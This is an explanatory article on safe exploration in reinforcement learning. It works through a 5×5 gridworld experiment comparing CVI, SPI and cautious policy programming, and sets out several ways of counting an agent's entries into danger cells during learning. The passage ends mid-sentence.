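# Measuring safety during learning in gridworlds with penalty regions

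## Learning to reach a goal in a grid with danger cells

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. After each action, the agent receives a number as its reward and adjusts its behaviour. When some actions are harmful, the agent may have to take them, often more than once, before it learns to avoid them. Researchers study this problem in gridworlds, small boards of square cells on which the agent travels from a start to a goal while some cells carry a penalty. Visits to penalty cells are easy to record, so researchers can measure how dangerous the learning itself was.

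### The board and its vocabulary

*Cautious Policy Programming* (Zhu, Kitamura and Matsubara, 2021) compares three learning algorithms on a 5×5 grid. The agent starts at the upper left and has to reach the lower right, where it receives a reward of +1. Two danger cells lie near the centre, and each step into one of them brings a penalty of 1. Every step also brings a penalty of 0.1, wherever it leads. A forerunner of that work, *Ensuring Monotonic Policy Improvement in Entropy-regularized Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), used the same rewards and explains that the 0.1 penalty encourages the agent to reach the goal quickly.

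*Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook by Sutton and Barto (2018), defines all the standard terms for describing such a problem. The *state* is the agent's situation, which here is the cell it occupies. The *actions* are up, down, left and right. With some *slip probability*, the agent moves in a direction other than the one it chose. The *reward* is the number that follows each action: −0.1 for an ordinary step, −1.1 for a step into a danger cell and +0.9 for the step onto the goal.

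A *policy* gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. Before training, the agent might choose each of the four directions with probability one quarter in every cell, and after training it might always move right along the top row and then down the last column. An *episode* is one attempt, which begins in the start cell and ends when the agent reaches the goal or a step limit. The agent then returns to the start.

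The *return* is the cumulative reward from one episode. The goal lies four columns and four rows away from the start, so no path can take fewer than 8 moves, and a path along the top edge and down the right-hand side takes exactly 8 without touching the centre. If no move slips, its return is

8 × (−0.1) + 1 = 0.2.

An 8-move path with one danger entry earns 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The safe route on this board is as short as any other, so the agent does not have to trade speed for safety. But an agent that doesn't know this has no reason to prefer the safe route. There are 70 8-move routes, and a danger cell in the centre would lie on 36 of them.

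Many algorithms do not add rewards up at face value. They apply *discounting*, which makes later rewards count for less: the algorithm multiplies the reward of the second step by a number γ between 0 and 1, that of the third step by γ², and so on. The safe path then has the return

−0.1 × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ⁷) + γ⁷.

With γ = 1 this is 0.2, as before. With γ = 0.99 it is about 0.16, and with γ = 0.9 it is about −0.09, because the goal's +1 arrives last and is discounted most. The path is the same in all three cases, and it is still worth taking at γ = 0.9, where wandering forever would give a return of −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1. But to compare returns from two experiments, a reader has to know the discounting in each. Returns in the examples below are undiscounted unless the text gives a γ.

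A *value function* assigns to each state the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows a given policy. Under the safe policy, without slips, the last cell before the goal has a value of 0.9, the one before it 0.8, and so on back to 0.2 at the start. Slips lower these values, especially beside the danger cells. Suppose the slip probability is 0.1 and slips divide evenly among the three unintended directions. Each move made next to a danger cell, but not aimed at it, then has a 1 in 30 chance of ending inside it, which lowers the expected return by about 0.033. A route that stays away from danger cells therefore has a higher value than an equally long route that passes beside them. Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate values of this kind and shift the policy towards the actions that lead to higher ones.

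### Exploring without a map

The agents start without a map of the grid, its rewards and its slip probabilities, so they cannot calculate the best policy before moving. They learn that a cell is dangerous by stepping into it and that an untried route is good by trying it. Sutton and Barto describe the resulting dilemma between exploitation (using the actions that have worked so far) and exploration (trying others). An agent that does only one of the two fails at the task. The agent also has to repeat an action many times to estimate its value, because a single bad outcome may have been bad luck.

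Two danger cells can produce many danger entries. Each borders four other cells, so eight combinations of cell and direction lead into danger. A simple learner keeps a separate estimate for each combination, so learning the penalty for moving right into a danger cell does not change its estimate for moving down into the same cell. Even without slips, it may incur eight penalties to learn about two cells, and it will incur more if each penalty shifts the estimate only part of the way toward its correct value.

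The *behaviour policy* is the policy the agent follows while gathering data, including its exploratory moves, and it can be much more dangerous than the policy the agent is learning. Sutton and Barto demonstrate this with a gridworld in which the shortest route to the goal runs along the edge of a cliff. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, while stepping off the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. Their agents follow an ε-greedy rule, taking the best action found so far except for 10% of the time, when they pick a direction at random. Q-learning estimates the reward that the best possible behaviour would earn, ignoring future random moves. It learns the values of the optimal path along the edge, but the agent keeps falling off because some of its moves are random. Sarsa estimates the reward that the agent's actual behaviour earns, including random moves, and learns a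 longer path away from the edge. As a result, Sarsa collects more reward during learning, even though Q-learning learns the better route.

An agent that picks one of the four directions at random on a tenth of its steps has a 2.5% chance of stepping off at each cell along the edge, and about a 22% chance over ten such cells. If the experimenter gradually reduced the random moves to nothing, both algorithms would end up with the same optimal policy, so inspecting the finished policies would not reveal the falls during training.

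Safety after learning is different from safety during learning. A test of the finished policy measures only the harm the agent would do from then on, so it misses any harm done during training. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained two agents for a million steps each on a task in which a robot has to cross an island without entering the water. Both agents learned to solve the task, but both stepped into the water more than 100 times during training. This does no damage in a simulator, but a real robot that is not waterproof would have been ruined the first time.

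Researchers call the task of preventing such harm the safe exploration problem. In the influential paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed it among five research problems about accidents with learning systems. They asked how to keep exploration from having "negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploration". Their example was an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but never try a wet mop on an electrical outlet. Common exploration rules such as ε-greedy have no mechanism for avoiding such actions. Engineers often worked around the problem by hard-coding a safe response, such as making a helicopter climb whenever it came too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues expected this approach to fail once designers could no longer list everything that might go wrong. They also suggested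 a suite of toy environments with pitfalls that could catch unwary agents but were regular enough for a clever agent to predict.

The 2016 wording weighs the harm against what the agent gains by exploring, but more recent formulations are stricter. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) allow the agent to perform poorly while it learns but require it to stay within its safety limit in every episode. Few methods achieve this. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) still describe safe exploration as a fundamental challenge and note that many algorithms for constrained problems, which pair a reward with a limit on harm, ensure safety only once learning has converged.

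Vignola and colleagues also note that without some prior knowledge of the environment, nobody can certify any policy as safe. An agent that starts on the 5×5 board with a blank table has no such knowledge, so requiring zero danger entries would be unreasonable. Its first entry is weak evidence against its algorithm, but a fiftieth is stronger evidence.

### Learning curves and trials

The usual picture of an agent's progress is a learning curve, which plots return against experience. Experience is measured in episodes or in *iterations*, where an iteration is one round of collecting experience and updating the policy. On the 5×5 board, the curve would typically start well below zero, because a wandering agent loses 0.1 for each step and another 1 each time it enters a danger cell. It would then climb towards 0.2, or towards a lower value if moves can slip.

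A single learning curve is poor evidence about an algorithm because slips and exploratory moves are random, and an early accident can change how the rest of the learning goes. Experimenters therefore run many *trials*. Each trial is a complete, independent repetition of learning from scratch with its own random seed, the number that fixes the computer's sequence of random choices. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the same method in the same environment can produce completely different learning curves under different seeds, and uses 30 seeds for every combination of method and environment.

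How many trials are enough depends on how much their results differ, which nobody knows beforehand. According to *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), five are almost never sufficient for a strong claim, and even 30 can be too few if the results are heavily skewed. The safety benchmark *CRAX* (2026) compared results from 3 seeds with results from 20. With 3 seeds, the uncertainty bands of the methods overlapped for most of the training, so their ranking was unclear. On two tasks, the uncertainty looked smaller with 3 seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 gave different ones. Running many trials is easier on small boards, where each trial takes very little computing time; Zhu and colleagues ran 100.

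### What grids are good for, and what they leave out

The main reason to use a board this small is that it allows exact computation. With 25 cells and four directions, the agent's estimates fit in a table of 100 numbers. An experimenter who knows the rewards and slip probabilities can find the true value of every cell by solving a system of linear equations, one per cell. Each equation sets a cell's value equal to the average reward of the next move plus the discounted value of wherever that move leads. Sutton and Barto solve such a system for a different 5×5 board.

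On larger problems the agent needs an approximation, usually a neural network, in place of the table. If its performance then drops, it is hard to tell whether the network's errors or the rule for updating the policy caused the drop. Zhu and colleagues chose a grid with tables for this reason. Leike and colleagues also value grids because the learning problem is simple and there are few confounding factors.

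They also regard a grid as a minimal safety check, because an algorithm that behaves unsafely there is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated real environment. This is sensible, but a failure on a grid can result from poor settings as well as from an unsafe algorithm. Their own agents explored by random moves, an inefficient way to cover a grid, and needed a good deal of tuning to do well even on the visible reward.

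Success in a gridworld is weaker evidence than failure because, as Leike and colleagues concede, a set of tests can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none. They also concede that their gridworlds overlook every problem that arises from the complexity of harder tasks. Some algorithms have strong guarantees of safety during learning on problems small enough to fit into tables, but Vignola and colleagues observe that these algorithms do not scale well to continuous problems such as controlling a robot.

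The danger is also mild. An agent that enters a danger cell on the 5×5 board receives a penalty of 1 and continues, so the worst it can suffer is a low score. Amodei and colleagues made the same point about video games and contrasted them with the real world, where a bad action may destroy the agent or trap it in a state it cannot leave. The number of danger entries on this board therefore does not predict accidents elsewhere. The board is better suited to testing safety measurements, because an experimenter can calculate the true values and log every step to check what each measurement captures and misses.

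Four measurements are relevant here. *Danger entries* are the steps into danger cells throughout learning. *Return*, plotted as a learning curve, combines the penalties for these steps with the step costs and the reward for reaching the goal. *Policy oscillation* refers to drops in return from one iteration to the next. *Maximum divergence* is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between two successive policies in any state. Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.

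## One experiment in full: three algorithms on a 5×5 grid

Lingwei Zhu and Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in Japan described the 5×5 grid experiment in their 2020 paper, *Ensuring Monotonic Policy Improvement in Entropy-regularized Value-based Reinforcement Learning*. When a learning agent updates its policy, the new policy often performs worse than the old one, and they were looking for an update rule that never makes the agent worse. Safety was one of their reasons, because a bad update deployed without a check might crash a self-driving car.

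Zhu and colleagues reported the experiment again in July 2021 with a modified algorithm and revised that paper twice, the last time in January 2022. A final version appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* in November 2023, under the names of Zhu and Matsubara alone. The 2020 and 2021 descriptions of the board match almost sentence for sentence, and the listing of the 2021 paper notes the overlap. The two papers are best read as reporting one experiment, possibly rerun with the newer algorithm, so their agreement is not a replication.

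Research on cautious updates has since moved on to problems too large for tables. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025), for example, proves guarantees that apply to a certified underestimate of a policy's value, because the exact value can't be obtained on such problems. The older experiment's protocol is short enough to describe in one paragraph, and a reader can check most of it with simple arithmetic.

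### The protocol

In each trial the agent had 30 iterations to learn. An iteration was one episode, which ended at the goal or after 20 steps, followed by one update. Zhu and Matsubara set these tight limits to test sample efficiency, meaning how well an agent learns from little experience. A trial therefore lasted at most

30 × 20 = 600 steps,

and at least 240, since no episode can reach the goal in fewer than 8. Each algorithm went through 100 trials, or at most 60,000 steps in all.

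Six hundred steps are few even for this board. The agent has 100 estimates to learn, so it could try each move only about six times even if it spread its steps evenly, which it cannot do because every episode starts in the same corner. If a move against the edge leaves the agent in place, an agent that picks directions at random needs about 107 steps on average to reach the opposite corner. Most of the earliest episodes must therefore have hit the 20-step limit without reaching the goal. The return for such an episode is −2, minus 1 for each danger entry.

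Moves could slip with probability 1 − *p*, in Zhu and Matsubara's notation. The agent used tables, which ruled out approximation error, but its estimates could still be wrong. An entry based on six visits can be far off when moves slip, and an update that relies on it can do harm.

Zhu and Matsubara also tuned the parameters to get the best performance. They do not explain how they searched, what they counted as performance, or whether the three algorithms shared any settings. The curves therefore show algorithms that were tuned to this grid to an unknown extent. Tuning also adds entries into danger cells, since each setting tried means at least one more agent learning from scratch. On a real machine, a count of dangerous entries during learning would have to include those made during tuning.

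The published learning curves show the mean return over the 100 trials at each iteration, with a shaded band of one standard deviation on either side.

### How CVI, SPI and CPP update the policy

All three agents compute the same kind of update. They differ in how much of it they put into practice.

Kozuno, Uchibe and Doya (2019), in *Theoretical Analysis of Efficiency and Robustness of Softmax and Gap-Increasing Operators*, proposed conservative value iteration (CVI), which supplies the update. A plain learner would switch to whichever action currently has the highest estimate. CVI softens this by adding two terms to the reward. The agent earns a bonus, weighted by a number τ, for entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. It pays a charge, weighted by σ, for divergence from its previous policy. The best policy under these terms has a simple form. The new probability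 of an action is proportional to

(old probability)^(σ/(τ+σ)) × exp(Q/(τ+σ)),

where Q is the estimated value of taking that action.

Suppose all four directions have a probability of 0.25, and one of them has an estimate 1 lower than the others because it led into a danger cell. The update cuts that direction's probability to 0.11 if τ + σ = 1, and to about 0.002 if τ + σ = 0.2. So the same penalty can make the agent less likely to go that way again or almost stop it from doing so, depending on these two settings. Neither setting guarantees that the new policy is better than the old one, because the estimates may be wrong.

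Safe policy iteration (SPI) adds such a guarantee. Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues (2013), in *Safe Policy Iteration*, proposed to search at each iteration for the policy with the highest guaranteed improvement over the current one. Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Iteration*, later expanded the method into an 83-page article. In the version on the grid, the agent computes CVI's new policy and then mixes it with the old one:

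mixed policy = ζ × new policy + (1 − ζ) × old policy.

The mixing weight ζ lies between 0 and 1. Sham Kakade and John Langford introduced this kind of mixing in 2002, and SPI improves on how the weight is chosen. The weight rises with the expected gain from the new policy. It falls as the two policies differ more in the cell where they differ most, and as the gains vary more across the grid. Finding these quantities requires searching every cell and action. This is easy with 25 cells, so SPI could compute its weight as exactly as the agent's estimates allowed. On a large problem, the search would need far too many samples.

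A small weight on the new policy protects the agent from a bad update. If the old policy steps from some cell into danger with probability 0.05, and a faulty update raises this to 0.65, a weight of 0.1 keeps the mixed policy's probability at 0.11. But mixing slows good updates just as much. If the old probability is 0.25 and the new one is 0.05, the mixed policy still steps into danger with probability 0.23.

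Cautious policy programming (CPP), which Zhu and Matsubara called MI-CVI in 2020, avoids the search. CVI's two extra terms already limit how far one update can move the policy, so CPP replaces the searched quantities with a ceiling that depends only on the algorithm's settings and the number of iterations so far. The agent then only has to estimate the new policy's expected average gain from experience. Because the ceiling is a worst case, CPP's bound is looser than SPI's, and CPP should choose a smaller weight for the same expected gain. For the same gain and settings, the 2021 formula gives a quarter of the 2020 weight, unless the weight has already reached its maximum of 1.

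When the estimated gain is negative, no weight has a guarantee. The 2020 algorithm can then reject the update, perturb the old policy slightly and gather new experience. In the later version, the agent skips the mixing step and collects more data.

Zhu and colleagues report that, on the grid, the mixed policy served only as the behaviour policy, and the agent computed the next update from the unmixed policies. They did this because the ceiling holds for policies of CVI's form, which a mixture of two such policies generally lacks. Taken literally, this makes CPP's caution rather mild, since an agent with a weight near 0 acts on the policy from one update earlier but still learns at full speed. In the paper's general pseudocode, the mixture instead overwrites the updated policy, so a run of small weights would hold the agent near its starting behaviour for many iterations.

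CVI is the special case in which the mixing weight ζ is always 1. The three agents therefore differed only in this weight, provided that they shared their other settings.

### What the experiment found

SPI collected the most reward, CPP collected nearly as much, and CVI converged later than both. Zhu and Matsubara had expected SPI to outperform CPP on a grid small enough to compute the exact weight.

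CVI also oscillated more, meaning that its return dropped further from one iteration to the next. The difference between CVI and CPP was statistically significant at the 5% level, but the difference between SPI and CPP was not. The 2020 paper interprets this as suggesting that CPP is as effective as SPI on small problems. That slightly overstates the result, because a non-significant difference means only that 100 trials did not detect a difference. In the later paper, Zhu and colleagues describe CPP's oscillation as slightly worse than SPI's and attribute this to the looser bound. Neither paper gives numerical oscillation values for the grid, so readers cannot judge the size of the difference.

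The revised paper also makes a weaker main claim. The 2020 version states that experiments verified that the algorithm ensures monotonic improvement. The January 2022 revision states that the algorithm can "approximately ensure" such improvement on low-dimensional problems. The second wording fits the evidence better, since CPP's return did sometimes drop, though some of those drops may have come from slips rather than from a worse policy.

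The 2020 paper also plots the maximum divergence between successive policies. For both SPI and CPP, the divergence rose during the first iterations, peaked around the middle of learning and then fell steadily to zero. Zhu and Matsubara linked the rise to the discovery of better policies and the fall to convergence. They mainly used the plot, which the later paper omits, to show that CPP behaved much like SPI while needing less computation.

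In a follow-up experiment, also with 100 trials, the agents had to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. Position and speed vary continuously in this task, so the agents needed approximate estimates and SPI could no longer compute its weight exactly. When SPI estimated the weight from the available samples, the weight was far too large and the return oscillated wildly. When it used a safe general formula instead, the average weight was 1.69 × 10⁻⁶, too small to change any probability by more than about two millionths in one update. CPP's weight grew smoothly from about 0 to about 1, and its return oscillated much less. The 2020 and 2021 papers both print 1.69 × 10⁻⁶, although the training budget grew from 30 iterations of 200 steps to 80 iterations of 500, so the number may have been carried over. The pendulum task has no danger region, so this experiment doesn't measure danger entries.

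### The missing count of danger entries

In 2020, Zhu and Matsubara wrote that CVI learned policies that "hit red rectangles more often" than CPP's, and that this delayed CVI's convergence. The red rectangles are the danger cells in their drawing of the board. The claim about danger cells is the most important one for safety, and Zhu and colleagues repeated it in 2021, using the words "visited danger regions". But neither experiment section includes a count of danger entries.

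Apart from proofs, the appendix of the 2021 paper covers only the experiments on Atari video games, so it does not give the missing settings for the grid. For Atari, it lists the layers of the neural network, a discount of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.0001. It also gives CPP's entropy weight as 0.0124 and its divergence weight as 0.001, after a search over 300 sets of parameters on the game *Space Invaders*.

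| Item for the grid experiment | Zhu and Matsubara, 2020 | Zhu and colleagues, 2021, revised 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the board, in the text | not given | 5×5 |
| Slip probability | 1 − *p*, no value | 1 − *p*, no value |
| Discount and regularisation weights | no values | no values |
| Learning curves | yes | yes |
| Comparison of oscillation | yes | yes |
| Plot of maximum divergence | yes | no |
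| Count of danger entries | no | no |

The authors may well have looked at a count of danger entries, since their simulator had to detect each one to apply the penalty, or watched the agents move. But readers have only the learning curves and the oscillation values, and the curves are the more direct evidence.

Let R be the undiscounted return of an episode, n its number of steps and D its number of danger entries, and let G be 1 if the agent reached the goal and 0 if it did not. Then

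R = G − 0.1 × n − D, and so D = G − 0.1 × n − R.

The term G − 0.1 × n ranges from −2, when the agent takes 20 steps without reaching the goal, to 0.2, when it reaches the goal in 8 steps. The mean number of danger entries per episode therefore lies between −2 − R and 0.2 − R, where R is now the mean return, and it can't be negative.

When the mean return is high, the range of possible danger entries is narrow. An algorithm with a mean return of 0.1 averages at most 0.1 danger entries per episode. A mean of −2.5 implies at least half an entry per episode, because wandering alone can lower the return by at most 2. The range is wider between these extremes, and a mean of −1 is compatible with anything from no danger entries to 1.2 per episode.

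To prove from the returns alone that CVI entered danger more often than CPP at some iteration, their curves would have to lie more than 2.2 apart. A smaller gap has other possible explanations. If CVI's mean return was 0.5 lower, its agents may have stepped into danger once in every second trial, or they may have taken five more steps in every trial without entering danger at all. (If the authors plotted discounted returns, which they do not specify, the exact limits change but the problem stays.)

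The design of the algorithms also doesn't tell us which one enters danger more often over 30 iterations. Mixing keeps an agent close to its previous policy, which helps only if that policy already avoids the danger cells. At the start of learning, an agent whose estimates are all equal chooses its directions at random, so from a cell next to a danger cell it steps in a quarter of the time. During the first iterations, a cautious agent may therefore enter danger more often than CVI, which acts on each new estimate at once. Later, mixing can prevent relapses like the jump from 0.05 to 0.65. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the slip probability and the tuned settings, which are also missing.

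The plots show that on this board, with these limits and after tuning, CVI took longer than CPP to reach a good return, and its return dropped more along the way. More danger entries would plausibly explain both findings, because one entry lowers the return as much as ten ordinary steps. But this is the paper's explanation for the curves, which do not measure danger entries.

An extra column giving each algorithm's mean number of danger entries per trial, with the spread over the 100 trials, would have shown whether CVI entered danger more often. Columns for the mean number of steps and the share of episodes that reached the goal would have been nearly as useful, because a reader could have used them to calculate the mean number of entries with the formula above.

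The number of steps also matters because a slow learner spends more time on the board. Its episodes run to the limit, while a fast learner's end at the goal. Suppose that in each trial CVI had made 30 danger entries in 600 steps and CPP 20 in 400. Both agents would have entered danger on 5% of their steps, and CVI would have made more entries only because it took more steps.

The claim that danger entries delayed CVI's convergence also requires a count of those entries for each iteration. CVI's extra entries may have caused the delay if they came before its curve fell behind, but if they came afterwards, the delay probably caused them, since an agent that has not yet found the goal keeps wandering past the danger cells.

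## Counting entries into danger during learning

An experimenter who logs every step an agent takes while learning can count danger in several ways, and the choice of method can change which of two algorithms looks safer.

### Five counts from one short run

Suppose that two danger cells lie side by side on the bottom edge of a 5×5 board, in the third and fourth columns. A move against the edge leaves the agent in place. The agent makes four attempts under a 20-step limit:

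- In episode 1, it steps into a danger cell on step 8, pushes against the edge on step 9 and stays where it is, moves into the other danger cell on step 10 and leaves on step 11. It never finds the goal.
- In episode 2, it wanders for 20 steps without meeting either danger or the goal.
- In episode 3, it steps into a danger cell on step 8, leaves at once and reaches the goal on step 12.
- In episode 4, it takes a safe route of 8 steps.

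The run lasts 20 + 20 + 12 + 8 = 60 steps.

| Count | Value | How it comes about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Danger entries | 3 | steps 8 and 10 of episode 1, step 8 of episode 3 |
| Steps spent inside | 4 | the three entries, plus the failed move on step 9 of episode 1 |
| Share of episodes with at least one entry | 50% | episodes 1 and 3 out of four |
| Entries per step | 0.05 | 3 / 60 |
| Time of the last entry | step 48 | 20 + 20 + 8 |

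Counting danger entries makes sense when each entry does its own damage, as when a robot knocks something over. Counting steps spent in danger is more useful when harm builds up over time, as when a robot stands in water. The two counts are always equal on Zhu and colleagues' board, because the danger cells are near the centre and have no edge beside them to hold the agent in place. The share of episodes with at least one entry suits a task that a single accident ruins, but it leaves out every entry after the first in an episode.

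Dividing by the number of steps makes runs of different lengths comparable. Researchers usually divide costs, which are danger signals recorded separately from the reward, rather than entries. The *cost rate* is the total cost over training divided by the number of environment steps. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, credit the measure to Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei, who proposed it for comparing how safely algorithms explore. Readers need the definition of cost to interpret a published rate, since the cost rate in the run above is 0.05 if each entry has a cost of 1, but about 0.067 if each step spent inside has a cost of 1.

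A rate can also fall without any gain in safety. If the agent had spent another 60 steps circling in a safe corner, it would still have entered the penalty region three times, but its entries per step would have halved to 0.025. It is better to report both the total and the rate.

### How the experiment's design changes the count

The rules of the board affect all five counts, sometimes as much as the algorithm does. One such rule is whether an entry ends the episode. In Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking task, a fall sends the agent back to the start without ending the episode. *Cliff Walking Problem* (Farsang, 2020), an interactive version of the task, also allows unlimited steps, so one episode can contain many falls. *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments* (Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta, 2024) ends the episode at the first collision,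 so an episode can contain at most one.

To see how much this matters, take an agent that has a 5% chance of entering danger on every step and never finds the goal. Under a 20-step limit, it averages one entry per episode if episodes continue after an entry. If an entry ends the episode, the average drops to

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Over 30 episodes, an agent that behaves the same way in both cases makes 30 entries in one and about 19 in the other. Entries per step stay at 0.05 because shortening the episodes reduces entries and steps in the same proportion. Real agents don't have a constant chance of entering danger, so this rule would change their rate somewhat too, but less than it would change the total.

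The step limit has a similar effect. Doubling it from 20 to 40 gives an agent that cannot yet find the goal twice as many steps in which to have an accident. A very short limit can prevent accidents altogether. A danger cell in the centre of the 5×5 board is four moves from the start, so an agent limited to three steps could not enter it, but it would not learn anything useful.

Slips put a floor under the count, which even perfect learning cannot remove. With the 10% slip probability of the earlier example, each step beside a danger cell has a 1 in 30 chance of ending inside it. If the agent's route includes four such steps, the chance of at least one entry in an episode is

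1 − (29/30)⁴ ≈ 12.7%,

ignoring the extra steps an agent needs after it has slipped. With a slip probability of 20%, the chance is about 24.1%. At 10%, an agent that followed this route from its very first episode would still average four entries in 30 episodes. Over 100 trials, that makes about 400 entries that have nothing to do with learning.

Zhu and colleagues do not give the slip probability, so a reader cannot tell whether four entries per trial on their board is good or bad. An experimenter who knows the slip probability can calculate exactly how many entries to expect from slips alone. This floor comes from the same kind of linear equations that give the value of each cell, with every danger entry counted as 1 and everything else as 0. Subtracting the floor from the measured count leaves the entries that came from learning. The floor depends on the agent's route, though. An agent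 that keeps one cell between itself and danger needs at least two slips to enter it, so its floor is much lower.

Slips also make the time of the last entry a poor sign that learning is complete. If every episode carries a 12.7% chance of an entry, an average of about seven clean episodes follow the last entry whether training lasts 100 episodes or 10,000, so the time of that entry reflects when the experimenter stopped training.

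### Cliff walking and the choice of policy to score

An experimenter must also decide whether to count the moves of the behaviour policy, which acts during learning, or those of the *greedy policy*, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value. Cliff walking is the standard example of how much this choice matters. Q-learning learns the shorter route there but falls more often than Sarsa during learning.

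The two algorithms differ in a single term. After each step, both shift their estimate for the action just taken towards a target:

Q-learning: reward + γ × (highest estimate in the next cell)

Sarsa: reward + γ × (estimate for the action the agent actually takes next)

Q-learning's target uses the best next move, which in a cell on the edge is a step along it, so the target doesn't include the danger of a random step downward. Sarsa's target uses the move actually taken, including any random step downward, so a few falls are enough to lower its estimates for moving along the edge.

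At a 10% exploration rate, the agent has a 2.5% chance of falling in each edge cell. With a penalty of 100, the expected loss is about 2.5 per cell, or about 25 for ten cells. Moving one row away from the cliff adds two steps, a loss of only 2, so the detour is clearly worthwhile unless the agent will stop exploring. The two losses balance at an exploration rate of about 0.8%. Below that rate, Sarsa should also learn the edge route, since it avoids the edge only because of its own random moves.

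This agrees with the theory. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that Sarsa with a fixed exploration rate converges to the values of the exploring policy. It converges to the optimal values only if exploration fades out while the agent still tries everything often enough. Farsang calculated values for an agent that always moves at random. The best route by those values climbs to the top of the grid before turning towards the goal. When Farsang removed the penalty for falling, the best route ran directly above the cliff again.

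More exploration also means more falls for Q-learning, which does not adapt its route to its exploration rate. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) compared Q-learning agents with exploration rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 on a cliff grid. The agent without random moves converged to an optimal policy, and agents with higher rates performed worse because they fell more often. The simulations used a learning rate of 1, so each new target replaced the old estimate, and the effect was less robust at lower learning rates. Random moves may still be needed on other boards. On a cliff grid every step gives a negative reward, so if the estimates start at zero, untried actions look better than tried ones and even a greedy agent will try them. On a board where a mediocre route to the goal yields a positive return, a greedy agent could settle on that route for good.

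*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* also notes that researchers often train Q-learning agents with random moves and then evaluate them without any. In that evaluation, neither finished policy falls off the cliff, and Q-learning scores better because its route is shorter. Q-learning scores worse when it is judged on the moves it made during learning.

Entezami and colleagues also found Sarsa safer than Q-learning during training, on a harder task. Their agents had to pass a moving obstacle on three randomly generated 15×15 grids. Each of the 20 runs lasted 2,000 episodes, with an exploration rate of 0.2. Collisions ended 28.7%, 14.8% and 12.9% of Q-learning's training episodes on the three grids, and 17.0%, 10.1% and 9.2% of Sarsa's. On the first grid, that is about 574 collisions per run for Q-learning and 340 for Sarsa. Sarsa also collected more reward during training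 on every grid. The table doesn't include results for the final greedy policies, so it confirms only the part of the cliff result that concerns safety during exploration.

Their main experiment also raises the question of whether to count collisions that happen before the main training. Entezami and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise cells from which a collision could follow within two steps, and had the agent switch to a fixed, cautious policy whenever the classifier detected one. Q-learning's collision rate on the first grid fell from 28.7% to 6.2%, and Sarsa's from 17.0% to 1.1%. But the classifier learned from 4,000 earlier episodes on a smaller grid, where the agent moved with an exploration rate of 0.6 and its collisions supplied the training examples. The collision rates exclude these episodes, although there were twice as many of them as in the main training. Excluding them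 is reasonable if the earlier training takes place in a simulator, as they intend. If it took place on a real machine, the total number of collisions could easily be higher than without the classifier.

### An agent that never entered danger

On some grids, an agent can learn a task without ever entering a danger cell. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, tested this on a grid of five islands. The agent starts on a central island of 7×7 safe cells. Four 5×5 islands surround it, one in each direction, behind a line of danger cells one cell wide. The goal is on one of these outer islands, so the agent has to jump across the danger line to reach it. The agent can step one cell or jump two, but its moves slip 60% of the time, landing it to the left or right of its target. Entering a danger cell ends the episode.

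Of the three ordinary algorithms, ε-greedy exploration entered an average of 915 unsafe states. R-Max, which treats any action it hasn't tried enough as if it led to the best possible outcome and so tries everything, averaged 5,016. Model-based interval estimation (MBIE), which explores only where a good route might lie, averaged 85. Roderick and colleagues' own algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), never entered an unsafe state, and neither did versions of R-Max and ε-greedy that they restricted to actions already shown to be safe.

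In a second task, a simple platform game, the ordinary algorithms also entered unsafe states: MBIE entered 83, R-Max 542 and ε-greedy 768. R-Max was by far the worst on the islands but did better than ε-greedy in the game, so counts from one environment do not establish a general ranking.

ASE's record depends on the information the agent was given before it started. It had a list of safe actions, which covered the central island except for its corners and included every action certain to keep the agent there. It also had the rewards, which identified the dangerous cells, so it only had to learn where its moves would take it. Finally, it was given the facts that the same action has the same effect in any two cells within five steps of each other and that every possible outcome has at least a certain minimum probability.

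With this knowledge, the agent can practise jumping on the central island. It learns there that a jump lands on its target 40% of the time and one cell to the side otherwise, so it can work out every cell in which a jump across the danger line might end. It does not cross until all of those cells are safe and it has established a safe way back. To avoid unnecessary practice, ASE first calculates the route it would take if everything uncertain turned out well, and then gathers the experience needed to prove that route safe.

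The guarantee is that, with high probability, the agent takes no dangerous action at any time during learning. Roderick and colleagues distinguish this from the much weaker guarantee that each step is safe with high probability. An agent with a 0.1% risk per step has a 45% chance of at least one accident in 600 steps, and an accident is certain if it runs forever.

The experiment alone would be modest evidence of ASE's safety. The published learning curves average five trials, and if ASE's count of zero comes from the same five, it is statistically compatible with an accident in up to 45% of trials. The proof is much stronger evidence, provided that its assumptions hold. The agents on the 5×5 board lack the knowledge that the proof requires, so ASE's zero is not a fair standard for judging CVI, SPI or CPP.

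### Measuring severity with streaks

Two algorithms can have the same cost rate while one brushes against danger briefly and the other stays in it for long stretches. Eckel and colleagues argue that the long stretches are worse, because they do more harm and teach the agent less about where the danger begins. They propose a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. It uses the longest unbroken streak of steps with a cost in each episode. Episodes come in batches called *rollouts*, which an algorithm collects between two updates. For a rollout D,

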